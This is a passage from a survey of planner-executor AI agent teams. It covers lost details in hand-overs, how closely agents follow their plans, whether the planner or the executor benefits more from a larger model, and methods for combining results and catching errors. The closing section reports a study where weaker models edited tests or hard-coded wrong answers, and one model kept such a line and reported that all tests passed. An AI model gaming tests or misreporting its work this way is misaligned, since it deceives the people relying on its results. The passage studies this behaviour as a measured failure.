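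There are still good reasons to expect too much context to hurt. A model chooses its next action based on all the text in its context, and a planner's history is full of material about other subtasks, abandoned ideas and early guesses. An executor may mistake one of those guesses for a fact or start on work that belongs to another executor. Passing everything also fills the executor's context window, which removes one of the main reasons to delegate. If the planner needs an independent opinion, it should leave out its own reasoning. The Claude Code handbook similarly recommends a fresh subagent for independent judgement and a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation, for continuing the same line of thought.

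Selecting what to pass on is also risky because the planner can misjudge what is relevant or true. One GAIA question asked how many of twelve Chinese zodiac figures in a museum exhibition have a visible hand. AOrchestra's planner guessed the catalogue numbers and sent them to the first executor, which found that they belonged to unrelated works. The planner told the second executor to avoid those numbers, but also wrongly told it that the figures were probably from the Tang dynasty, when they were from the Qing. Later, an executor ran out of time after finding that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the planner passed this finding to the next executor. The system reached the correct answer, 11, on its tenth attempt.

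### Details that disappear on the way down

A planner can also have the right information and fail to write it down. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when AI agents build software for a business. A planner interviews a simulated customer, then delegates the programming to an executor that sees only the planner's written instructions.

In one case, the finished program was supposed to review contracts. Each contract would arrive in a data field whose name was in the planner's prompt, but the planner told the executor only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The executor guessed several field names, all of them wrong, so the program could not read the contracts.

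The researchers found the same kind of loss in 29 of 292 builds, or about 10%. All 29 were among the 126 builds that had to handle attached files, so the rate in that group was 23%. These figures are a minimum, because the researchers counted only missing field names, which they could check automatically, and a lost business rule would be much harder to detect.

Stronger models made this mistake less often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name in 18 relevant builds each, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in four, and GPT-OSS-120B, the worst, lost it in eight. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the executor the specification as a file, so that the planner doesn't have to paraphrase it. For exact material such as names, formats and legal definitions, this seems better than asking the planner to be careful.

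A hand-over can mention a condition but make it sound optional. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent correctly notes that an action must wait for a missing approval, but the hand-over then describes the approval as a formality. The researchers took 64 weakened hand-overs and added a full description of the condition: that work must stop, what is missing, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The share of cases in which the next agent recognised the condition rose from 6.2% to 99.2%. The tasks were artificial, and the executors' instructions let them proceed despite a mere caveat, which probably made the effect larger. But the repair is easy to copy. A planner should state what the executor has to do about a condition, as well as mentioning that it exists.

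### Do agents follow the plan?

Even a complete instruction helps only if the executor follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary agent loop, with the plan in the prompt. A program checked whether the agent completed the steps in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between.

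On three of the four benchmarks, the agents kept to the plan in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On the fourth, WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, the range was 42% to 68%. Agents followed longer plans much less often. On Mind2Web, another web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 73% of plans with fewer than four steps but only 6% of those with more than ten.

On a sample of 100 runs, the check's results agreed only modestly with the judgments of two human annotators, who agreed with each other about as modestly. The check also counts a run as a failure if the agent sensibly skips a step that turned out to be unnecessary.

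Forcing the agent to follow its plan had mixed results. The table shows success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on WebArena and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

| How the agent used its plan | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48% | 47% |
| Fixed plan, enforced without revision | 56% | 37% |
| Planner hands subgoals to workers | 84% | 54% |

A fixed plan helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other, so following the plan isn't enough. Using a planner with workers did better on both. In that setup, software gives each worker its subgoal in turn, so no agent has to follow a long list by itself.

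In this experiment, Oota and colleagues used the same model to write the plan and carry it out, so they didn't test a hand-over between different models. But if agents often depart from their own plans, there is little reason to expect an executor to follow ten steps written by a separate planner. Short subtasks are safer, and so are instructions that explain the goal, because the executor can then depart from the steps and still work toward the goal.

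### What the report leaves out

Reports also lose information, especially about what didn't work. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines search systems in which a planner sends factual questions to an executor. In one case, the executor couldn't open a web page because the site blocked automated visitors. Unless the executor mentions this, the planner can't tell whether there is no evidence or the executor couldn't look for it. The same problem would arise in the contract review if an executor couldn't read a scanned annex and reported only "not found".

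The planner may also reject a correct report. In another case, an executor correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the planner relied on its own guess of 2022 and judged the executor wrong. The planner had seen only the answer, not the pages that supported it. Requiring a quotation and page number, as in the longer contract instruction, at least gives the planner evidence to compare with its own guess.

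Telling executors to report failed searches brought only limited gains in that study. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) may explain why better reporting instructions don't always help. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played each game eight times and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played once each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough to state all the rules.

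All six models learned less from the notes than from their full history, losing 19% to 48% of the gain depending on the model. Asking the writer of each note for evidence or a structured list of confirmed and rejected ideas made little difference. Letting the writer read the full record of all earlier games did help, because most of the loss had come from summarising earlier summaries. With the stronger models, notes of the same length then recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest.

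Liu tested a chain of successors, so the percentages don't apply directly to a planner with executors. But a planner that keeps only a running summary of its executors' reports also summarises summaries, as does a middle layer that condenses reports for the planner above it. Another problem is that an executor that reads one contract can't see a pattern that shows up only across several, so it can't know which details to include in its report.

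### When one executor's finding matters to another

If executors can't talk to each other, the planner has to pass findings between them. Anthropic gives the example of a code review in which one executor looks for security flaws and another assesses the overall design. If the first finds a flaw in how users log in, the second may need to reconsider its assessment. The first executor has to include the flaw in its report, and the planner has to notice that it affects the design and pass it on clearly. If each of these three steps works nine times out of ten, the finding reaches the second executor about 73% of the time.

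A planner can also correct its instructions between batches of work. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's Research system, the planner waited for a whole group of executors to finish before it continued, and it couldn't redirect them while they worked. Suppose such a planner starts all 200 executors in the contract review at once, and one of them notices a consent clause. The planner can't use the discovery until the others have finished looking for the wrong thing. Starting with 20 contracts takes longer overall, but it lets the planner correct the instruction before sending out the remaining 180.

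Some newer systems assign new work without waiting for a whole batch to finish. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, the planner reads each report as it arrives and can assign follow-up work while other executors are still busy. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes agents that coordinate through a shared record of the search instead of conversation. Whenever an agent finishes a task, the software updates the record, finds the gaps that are ready to fill and assigns the most important one.

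Files can carry details that a report would leave out. Anthropic recommends that executors save large results, such as code or data, in files and send the planner a reference, so that no agent has to copy the material between messages. In the tensor network project, a scout can leave a memo on useful existing theorems, and the planner attaches it for the agent that writes the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) keeps each executor's full transcript, so the planner can resume an old executor where it stopped. In the example of the contract with the missing master agreement, the planner could this way send the agreement to the executor that had already read the contract, instead of briefing a new one.

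It also helps to tell executors about failed attempts. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes a planner that directed executors to prove problems from a university mathematics competition. The planner assigned more than 80 executors to each of two hard problems and gave each executor several paragraphs of strategy. Many of them still attacked the same difficulty without a fundamentally new approach. The paper suggests detecting when several executors fail at the same point and stopping early, which is only possible if they report where they got stuck.

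## Whether the planner or the executor needs the larger model

A developer who can afford a large model in only one role has to choose between better planning and better execution. To find out which helps more, researchers change the model in one role and keep the other fixed. With one small and one large model, there are four combinations: both roles small, both large, only the planner large, and only the executor large. Few studies test all four, and their results conflict.

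### Larger planners in question answering

Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, varied the sizes of the planner and executor models on 3,869 questions, most of which require several facts from Wikipedia. The planner breaks a question into simple sub-questions and sends each one to a fresh executor, which sees only that sub-question. The executor searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia and returns a short answer with supporting passages. The planner has up to four rounds, and each executor has up to three turns.

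A third model, always Qwen3-32B (32B means 32 billion parameters), writes the final answer from the sub-questions and reports. If the planner wrote it, a better planner might score higher only because it writes better answers.

The researchers used five Qwen3 models, from 1.7B to 32B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has about 167 times as many parameters as the smallest Qwen3 model. Their main score was exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. With 1.7B executors, replacing the 1.7B planner with DeepSeek raised the score by 11.3 points, from 27.9% to 39.2%. Replacing the executors with DeepSeek as well added only 2.6 more points.

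One question was to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, the 7th Earl of Eglinton. As planner, DeepSeek had the 1.7B executors search for the earl's father and then for the father's mother, and they found both. The 1.7B planner started with the earl's mother instead. Its executor found her correctly, the planner then requested a search for her parents, and the system's final answer was the wrong person even though every search had succeeded.

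The large advantage for the planner depends heavily on DeepSeek, though. Cai and colleagues also tested teams with one model in both roles. Combining those scores with the others splits each upgrade of an all-1.7B team into two steps:

| Larger model | Points gained from a larger planner | Further points from larger executors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.4 | +4.3 |
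| Qwen3-32B | +6.1 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +11.3 | +2.6 |

Up to 14B, the planner and the executor benefit about equally from a larger model. The planner benefits more only with the two largest models. Almost half of its 11.3-point gain comes from the step from Qwen3-32B to DeepSeek, which changes the model family as well as the size.

The order of the upgrades may also matter, but the researchers never tested a small planner with large executors. Large executors might partly make up for a small planner's poor sub-questions, for instance by reporting related facts. In that case, upgrading the executors would help more if it came first, and upgrading the planner afterwards would help less.

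Splitting the roles improved on a single agent at every model size, by 4.5 to 8.6 points. For the smaller models, some of that gain may come from having Qwen3-32B write the team's answer, since a single agent wrote its own. The comparison is fairer for Qwen3-32B, which did all the work in both arrangements and gained 5.5 points from the split.

### Reasoning in the planner

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, also concluded that the planner limits the team's performance. Their planner directs one executor that searches the web, one that writes and runs Python code, and one that reads files. They combined 8B and 32B planners with 1.7B, 8B and 32B executors, all from the Qwen3 family. They also switched explicit reasoning on or off, where a model with it on works through a problem in writing before it acts.

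These are some of their scores on GAIA, the benchmark for general assistants:

| Planner | Which agents reason | 1.7B executors | 8B executors | 32B executors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 7.9% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| 8B | Planner only | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% |
| 32B | All | 22.4% | 21.2% | 23.6% |

When the 8B planner used reasoning, executor size made almost no difference. The scores of 23.0% and 23.6% correspond to 38 and 39 of GAIA's 165 validation tasks. With reasoning off in every model, the 8B planner's team solved 13 tasks with the smallest executors and 22 with the largest.

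The experiment gives good evidence that reasoning in the planner helps, but little that a planner with more parameters does. With 8B executors and reasoning on in every agent, the 8B planner solved 41 tasks and the 32B planner solved 35. Żywot and colleagues describe the gains from a larger planner as moderate, and smaller than those from turning on reasoning in the 8B planner. Turning on reasoning in the executors alone raised the 8B team's score only from 12.7% to 15.8%.

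Reasoning may also make executor size matter less by giving the executors less to do. Planners averaged 1.1 tool calls per question with reasoning and 2.7 without it. The executors added little at any size. A single 8B agent with the same tools and reasoning solved 36 tasks, two fewer than the 8B team with a reasoning planner.

### Training a small executor

The remaining gap between small and large executors in the Wikipedia experiment arose because the small executor rarely reworded its query and searched again when the first search failed. The untrained 1.7B model searched more than once on only 11 of 6,348 sub-questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model than the Flash version, did so about 40% of the time.

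Cai and colleagues therefore trained the 1.7B model on examples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a method called distillation. To teach it when to search again, they used cases in which the teacher succeeded with two searches but failed when limited to one. This filter excluded unnecessary second searches, so the small model wouldn't learn to search twice when one search was enough. They also included correct answers that the teacher or the small model itself had found in a single search, to preserve what the small model could already do.

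With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the planner, the trained executor and Flash as executor both reached about 41.8% exact match, but the trained executor used 37% fewer tokens (4,758 against 7,577). The two also scored almost the same when a model judged whether each answer was correct in substance. The trained executor still matched Flash when GLM-5.1 was the planner, even though every training example came from a team led by Flash.

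Cai and colleagues also tested an 8B search agent that had been trained to answer whole questions by itself. It did worse as an executor than the 1.7B model trained for that role, using 2.2 times as many tokens. Its exact-match score was nearly as high, but the judging model accepted 54.6% of its team's answers, compared with 57.4% for the untrained 1.7B model. They think the agent was planning again after the planner had already simplified the question.

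This is strong evidence that a tiny executor can be enough for a narrow job, but the job was unusually well controlled. All the questions were in English, and the executors searched one fixed collection, to which earlier researchers had restored missing supporting documents. On the open web, an executor also has to handle blocked pages, unreliable sources and questions that may have no answer.

### Strong executors on a harder search

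Kim and colleagues got a different result in their side experiment with mixed teams. They gave each team of one planner and three executors 100 hard search questions from BrowseComp-Plus. They took a strong and a weak model from each of three companies and tried both ways of assigning the roles:

| Strong and weak model | Strong planner, weak executors | Weak planner, strong executors | Strong model throughout |
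|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% or 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

Mixed teams with strong executors did better than those with a strong planner for all three companies, but only by 2 to 5 points. The average difference is 4 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 if the runs were independent, so chance could easily explain it. The teams also had unequal resources, since those with strong executors had three strong agents and those with a strong planner had only one.

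The experiment is better evidence that weak executors can hurt performance. They lowered the score by 15 points with a GPT-5 planner and by 19 with a Gemini 2.5 Pro planner. These drops are too large to dismiss as noise and far larger than the 2.6-point difference in the Wikipedia experiment.

Kim and colleagues report that mixed teams with a planner scored on average 12.6 points below teams that used the strong model throughout. This figure is uncertain because the paper gives two scores for the all-Claude Sonnet 4.5 team: 43%, implied by its comparison table, and 32%, stated in a chart caption. If the lower score is correct, both mixed Claude teams beat the all-Sonnet team, and the average loss shrinks to 9.4 points.

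The average also includes a team with no weak model, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro planned for GPT-5 executors. That team scored 17%, the lowest of any mixed team. Perhaps models from different companies have trouble following one another's instructions. The researchers didn't tune their prompts for particular pairs, so doing that might fix some of the problem.

"Weak" is also relative here. GPT-5 nano, classed as weak, scores 59 on the study's general capability index, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is classed as strong and scores 55. The gap between strong and weak models is about the same for GPT-5 (12 points) and Claude (13 points), but the mixed GPT-5 teams lost 13 to 15 points, while the mixed Claude teams lost at most 6. The capability gap alone therefore doesn't predict how much a team loses by mixing models.

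When teams of peers voted on the answer, teams that mixed strong and weak models scored on average 2 points higher than teams made up only of the strong model. Two agents can outvote a weak third. But under a planner, each finding has to pass through both an executor and the planner, so a weak model in either role can spoil it.

An older experiment also favours strong executors. ReDel's *EMNLP Demo Experiments* tested GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo on FanOutQA, a set of questions that draw on many documents, and on the web tasks of WebArena:

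| Team or agent | FanOutQA | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo in both roles | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o planner, GPT-3.5 Turbo executors | 25.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o in both roles | 49.4% | 20.3% |
| Single GPT-4o agent | 39.4% | 16.2% |

On both benchmarks, upgrading the executors improved results more than upgrading the planner. The mixed team even did worse than GPT-4o working alone. But the weak executors also had context windows of about 16,000 tokens instead of 128,000, which could matter a great deal when the task is reading documents. As in the Wikipedia experiment, no team combined a weak planner with strong executors.

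### Fit to the role

In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested all 16 pairings of four commercial models on five benchmarks, and many pairings with smaller open models. In the basic teams of their test suite, AgentCARD, the planner writes one short plan and the executor carries it out, often over many turns. In one run on financial questions, the planner wrote 634 tokens per task on average and the executor read 239,071.

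To compare the roles, the researchers tested all four combinations of a weak and a strong model. They then calculated the Shapley value of each upgrade, a measure from game theory that averages an upgrade's effect over the two possible orders. Write $a_{SW}$ for the accuracy with a strong planner and a weak executor, and the other combinations in the same way. The values for the planner and the executor are:

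$$\phi_P = \frac{(a_{SW} - a_{WW}) + (a_{SS} - a_{WS})}{2}$$

$$\phi_E = \frac{(a_{WS} - a_{WW}) + (a_{SS} - a_{SW})}{2}$$

On MedAgentBench, which has agents work with simulated medical records, a team with 4B models in both roles scored 60%. Upgrading only the planner to 27B raised the score to 88%, while upgrading only the executor raised it to 62%. With 27B models in both roles, the score was 92%. Averaged over the two sizes of the other model, upgrading the planner adds $(28 + 30)/2 = 29$ points and upgrading the executor adds $(2 + 4)/2 = 3$.

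The answer was very different on other tasks:

| Benchmark | Task | Upgrade | Planner's value | Executor's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | Qwen3.5, 4B to 27B | +29.0 | +3.0 |
| SWEBench-Lite | Repairing software | Qwen3.5, 4B to 27B | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| SWEBench-Lite | Repairing software | GPT-OSS, 20B to 120B | +12.8 | +5.0 |
| MCP-Atlas | Using many kinds of tools | GPT-OSS, 20B to 120B | −1.5 | +12.6 |
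| IMO-AnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | GPT-OSS, 20B to 120B | −3.1 | +28.1 |
| FinanceBench | Questions about company filings | Qwen3.5, 4B to 27B | −5.7 | +34.3 |

Jiang and colleagues explain that MedAgentBench mostly requires choosing the one correct call to the records system, which a planner can do in advance, whereas FinanceBench requires long work with documents that no plan can replace. When they upgraded from one commercial model, MiniMax-M2.7, to a better one, GLM-5.1, the role that had gained more on each benchmark did so again. Most of those effects were smaller, but on software repair both roles gained more than 20 points.

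Size explains much less when models from different families work together. On software repair, GPT-5.4 scored 68.2% when it filled both roles, and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 20.2%. MiniMax was nevertheless the best executor for GPT-5.4's plans, and the pair scored 76.2%, but they scored only 48.1% with the roles reversed.

Two strong models can also work badly together. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 each scored above 66% on software repair when each filled both roles, but the team scored 32% when Claude planned for GLM. When GPT-OSS-20B, a far weaker model, planned for GLM, the team scored 72%. GLM probably either could use the weaker model's plans more easily or was freer to ignore them, since the weaker model is unlikely to understand software better than Claude. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

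The scores may be less precise than the paper's margins of 2 to 3 points suggest. All eight software repair scores with GLM as the executor are multiples of 4%, which would fit a sample of 25 tasks. The margin would then be about 18 points either way. The difference between 32% and 72% would still be statistically significant, although it is one of the most extreme in a large table. The 8-point lead of GPT-5.4 and MiniMax over GPT-5.4 alone could be due to chance.

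That 8-point lead is also more useful than the 44-point gain that Jiang and colleagues report for the same team, because it is measured against the best single-model team at the same cost. The 44-point gain is measured against a blend of the two single-model teams at the same average cost, and the very weak MiniMax team lowers the blend's score.

A strong model can also help by reviewing the plan. On MCP-Atlas, GLM planned for MiniMax executors and scored 69.9%. When GPT-5.4 checked each plan before the executor started, the score rose to 83.8%, higher than the 80.4% with GPT-5.4 as planner and no reviewer. Adding GLM as a reviewer of GPT-5.4's plans lowered that 80.4% to 75.3%. From these few cases, the researchers conclude that a reviewer is worth adding only if it could plan the task better than the planner.

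### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the executor's job. In the Wikipedia experiment, it answers one simple question in at most three turns. In the GAIA experiment, it handles one kind of tool for a planner that makes few calls. In AgentCARD, it carries out the whole plan. It seems natural that a small model is enough for the two narrow jobs but often too weak to carry out a whole plan.

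AgentCARD's cost data allow a rough check, since an executor with more to do should account for more of the cost. The typical ratio of the executor's cost to the planner's was 2.1 for medical records, 4.3 for software repair, 6.2 for questions about company filings, 10.2 for the tool tasks in MCP-Atlas and 13.8 for olympiad mathematics. The planner mattered more on the two benchmarks with the lowest ratios, and the executor on the other three. This fits the explanation, but with only five benchmarks, a split this clean would happen by chance one time in ten.

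A small executor may or may not be enough for the contract review. It could probably quote a well-described clause, but noticing the consent requirement was a broader task, and the Wikipedia experiment didn't test that ability.

Hard searches could have a similar effect. A small executor that seldom searches twice does well if the first search usually succeeds, but poorly on BrowseComp-Plus, where it often fails. The Wikipedia results weakly support this. Replacing the 1.7B executor with DeepSeek lowered the judged score by 2 points on PopQA, where each question is about a single fact, but raised it by 4 to 9 points on the other four sets. However, an executor that has to search repeatedly also has a wider job, so these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

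The range of sizes also matters, because improving a planner may add little once it is good enough to break up the task correctly. The 1.7B planner that confused the earl's parents was clearly below that level. The weak planners on BrowseComp-Plus may have been above it, which would explain why strengthening them mattered no more than strengthening the executors. But nobody has measured this level independently of the team's score, so it is easy to choose one afterwards that fits any result. The level probably also depends on training, since developers have trained small planners to direct larger models.

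The evidence is clearest for reasoning, because Żywot and colleagues varied it while keeping the models and tools the same. In their teams, executor size mattered only when the planner didn't reason. They tested this interaction only on GAIA and within one family of models. The interaction may not explain the BrowseComp-Plus results, since that experiment never varied reasoning separately from the choice of model.

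The studies differ in which model writes the final answer, but this can explain only part of the conflict. In the BrowseComp-Plus teams, the planner combined the findings, which should have given a strong planner an extra advantage, but strong executors still did slightly better. In the Wikipedia experiment, a separate model wrote the answer, so the planner's gains must have come from its sub-questions and its decisions about when to stop. The AgentCARD executor finishes the task itself, which may be one reason it matters so much on financial questions and mathematics.

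An experiment has to vary both the width of the executor's job and model size on the same tasks to separate their effects. *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) does this for energy management in buildings. It pairs five models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-4o mini, as planner and executor in all 25 combinations. In two of its three modes, the planner chooses each tool and its settings, and the executor only carries out exact instructions. In the third, the planner sets a goal and the executor chooses the tools. Testing 53 requests with every combination and mode gives 3,975 runs. However, the requests have known correct steps, so the design can't separate the width of the job from the difficulty of an open-ended search.

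## Combining results and catching errors

Once the executors have reported, the planner has to turn their reports into one answer and keep their errors out of it.

### Joining, voting, synthesis and tests

The simplest method is to join the reports end to end. If each executor reads one contract and fills in one row of a table, a program can combine the rows without a language model. Joining adds no errors, but it doesn't correct any that are already in the reports.

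Voting requires several executors to do the same subtask. Three executors might read each contract, and the software would keep any answer that at least two of them gave. This suits short answers such as "found" or "not found", but two summaries will almost never match word for word. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes a stricter form in which the system acts only if agreement passes a set threshold. That makes sense when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

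In synthesis, the planner reads the reports and writes a new answer. It can notice that five contracts depend on the same master agreement, or that two reports contradict each other. Contradictions are a useful warning sign. Kim and colleagues found that contradictory text made up a median of 2.3% of the agents' reasoning in successful runs and 8.1% in failed ones. But the planner can also misread a correct report or leave it out.

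A test checks an executor's report against a rule before the planner uses the report. For example, a program could look for each quoted clause on the page the executor named. If a clause isn't there, the program returns the report with an error message and the executor tries again.

One invented fact or wrong tool call can spread through later rounds until its source is hard to find, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems. For example, if the planner accepts a false "not found" and tells other executors that a supplier is safe, their reports may repeat the mistake and seem to confirm it.

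### The chance that every part is right

Suppose a task has $n$ parts and each executor gets its part wrong with probability $p$. A check then catches and repairs a share $d$ of the errors. A part is still wrong afterwards only if the executor made an error and the check missed it, which has probability $p(1-d)$. If the parts are independent, the chance that all of them are right is:

$$P(\text{all right}) = \left(1 - p(1-d)\right)^n$$

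With 20 parts and an error rate of 5%, this is about 36% without a check and 82% with a check that catches four errors in five. Longer tasks need much better checks:

| Share of errors caught and repaired | All 20 parts right | All 200 parts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 82% | 13% |
| 95% | 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

These figures matter most when one wrong part spoils the whole result, as in a proof. They matter less for the lawyer's list of contracts, where a check that catches 80% of errors would leave about two of the 200 readings wrong and the rest usable.

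Errors are often not independent, though. Executors that run on the same model and follow the same instruction tend to share its blind spots. In the contract review, the planner's first instruction asked for the wrong clause, so all 200 executors could have missed the consent clauses together. Let $c$ be the chance of a shared fault like this, and suppose the check misses it because the checker works from the same instruction. Then:

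$$P(\text{all right}) = (1-c)\left(1 - p(1-d)\right)^n$$

If $c$ is 10%, the 82% in the example falls to 74%, and even a perfect check of the individual parts can't raise it above 90%, so someone also has to question the instruction itself.

Shared errors also make voting less useful. If three executors answer a yes-or-no question and each is independently wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. The chance of getting all 20 of 20 such questions right rises from 36% with one executor to 86% with three. If all three always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 36%, even though voting takes three times the work.

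Two checks that each catch 80% of errors together catch 96% if their misses are independent, but only 80% if they miss the same ones. It therefore makes sense to use a different model for the second check, or better still a different method.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The error amplification figures from Kim and colleagues mentioned earlier, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 under a planner, can't be ratios of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. Single agents in the study failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

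The number that compares failures is the task-level measure:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks solved. The trace-level figures, 17.2 and 4.4, are estimates of extra work based on the record, or trace, of each run. A team can do a lot of extra work and still reach the right answer.

The last column of this table applies the task-level formula to the average success rates:

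| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers without a planner | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Planner with executors | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Planner plus peer contact | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues give a task-level range of about 1.1 to 1.3, but by these averages only the independent agents fall within it. Teams with a planner failed about 15% less often than independent agents, a much smaller reduction than the drop from 17.2 to 4.4.

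The trace-level measure didn't help much to predict success either. In the study's regression, neither its own effect (p = 0.66) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.33) was significant. Its interaction with the single-agent baseline had a p-value of 0.022, but was not significant after correction for testing 19 coefficients. These results don't show that errors are harmless, because the researchers gave each arrangement the same value of the measure on all six benchmarks. The regression could therefore hardly separate the measure's effect from those of the arrangement's other properties, such as overhead.

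Independent agents have by far the highest value, which is also odd because they send each other no messages and, in the study's breakdown of errors, have no coordination failures. The 17.2 may therefore mostly reflect mistakes that several agents made separately and nobody corrected.

That breakdown is probably more useful to a designer. It builds on MAST, a taxonomy of team failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. MAST lists 14 ways in which teams fail, in three groups: unclear specifications, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. Kim and colleagues measured four kinds of error:

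| Kind of error | Baseline range | Independent agents | Planner with executors | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Accumulated calculation errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Coordination failure | Not applicable | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

A planner helped most with omissions and least with calculations. One likely reason is that a planner can see when one report lacks something another contains, but wrong numbers are harder to spot. Letting executors communicate with each other raised coordination failures to 12.4%.

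### Assigning work is easier than integrating it

Models seem better at handing out work than at putting the results together. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as planners on 400 tasks of eight types. Each planner saw only part of the material and couldn't use tools or answer by itself, so it had to delegate to executors it chose from six smaller models.

A separate model scored each planner from 0 to 100 on how it divided the task, delegated the parts and integrated the reports. Integration had the lowest scores overall, and weaker planners did especially badly at it. The drop was largest when the planner had to write a long survey of several research papers or fill a table from many web searches. The judge had instructions to penalise planners that ignored a report after waiting for it, or trusted one executor when the others disagreed.

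The judge's integration scores correlated fairly well with a human annotator's (0.73), so the two ranked runs in a similar way. But the judge may have been stricter about integration than about delegation, in which case 60 points for one would not mean the same as 60 for the other. A more direct test would give planners reports already known to be correct and count how often the final answer was still wrong.

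Gao and colleagues also compared ways of combining results on four of the task types:

| Method | Questions on many documents | Causes of software failures | Long surveys | Tables from web searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5 mini agent | 18.2 | 1.0 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| Best of several GPT-5 mini attempts | 20.7 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 17.7 |
| Vote among the six smaller models | 34.9 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 26.7 |
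| GPT-5.4 planner with executors | 48.8 | 10.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 |

Voting helped a good deal on some tasks, but not on software failures, because the small models almost never found the right cause and voting rarely had a correct answer to select. The planner's lead is harder to interpret because only its team included GPT-5.4.

A fairer comparison used Claude Haiku 4.5 both as the team's planner and as a single agent that could keep revising its work until it had spent as much as the team. On long surveys, revision raised the single agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, while the team scored 40.5. The team also did better on two of the other three task types. But the team could still call on five other models, so some of its advantage may have come from their different strengths.

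Planners can improve when they have notes on what worked in earlier runs. With such notes, GPT-5.4's score as planner rose from 48.2 to 54.7 on long surveys and from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so the gain on new kinds of work may be smaller. With Haiku as planner, notes from other task types lowered the score on web searches, in one case from 19.1 to 11.4.

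### When a teammate causes the problem

A planner must also cope with executors that withhold facts or hand over faulty work. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 240 tasks involving such problems. Each model worked first alone with all the facts, then in a small team where nothing went wrong, and finally in a team where a scripted teammate caused the problem. Only tasks the model had solved alone counted towards its score.

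Every model did worse once the teammate caused a problem, with drops ranging from 20.2 points for Gemini 4 Argon to 46.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures don't predict how much worse a planner would do if an executor did the same, because the teams were not hierarchies and some of the problems, such as a teammate who bargains hard over shared supplies, would rarely come up between a planner and its executors.

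Two of the eight kinds of problem are closer to a planner's job. In one, a teammate knows the deciding fact but doesn't realise it matters, like the executor that mentioned the consent requirement in passing. The model has to keep asking until it gets the fact. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, and the open models passed 30%.

In the other, the model takes over work in which a weaker model has cheated or written a false record. The flagship models passed 81% of these tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In one case, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input because a faulty test expected it. Claude Opus 5.5 took over, called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail.

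Showing the new model what its predecessor had changed helped with some forms of cheating. When the weaker model had edited a test, the edit survived in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17. When it had written a special case into the program, as Kimi K3 did, the special case survived in 16 of 24 runs instead of 22. A special case is harder to spot in a list of changes than an edited test because it may look like part of the solution.

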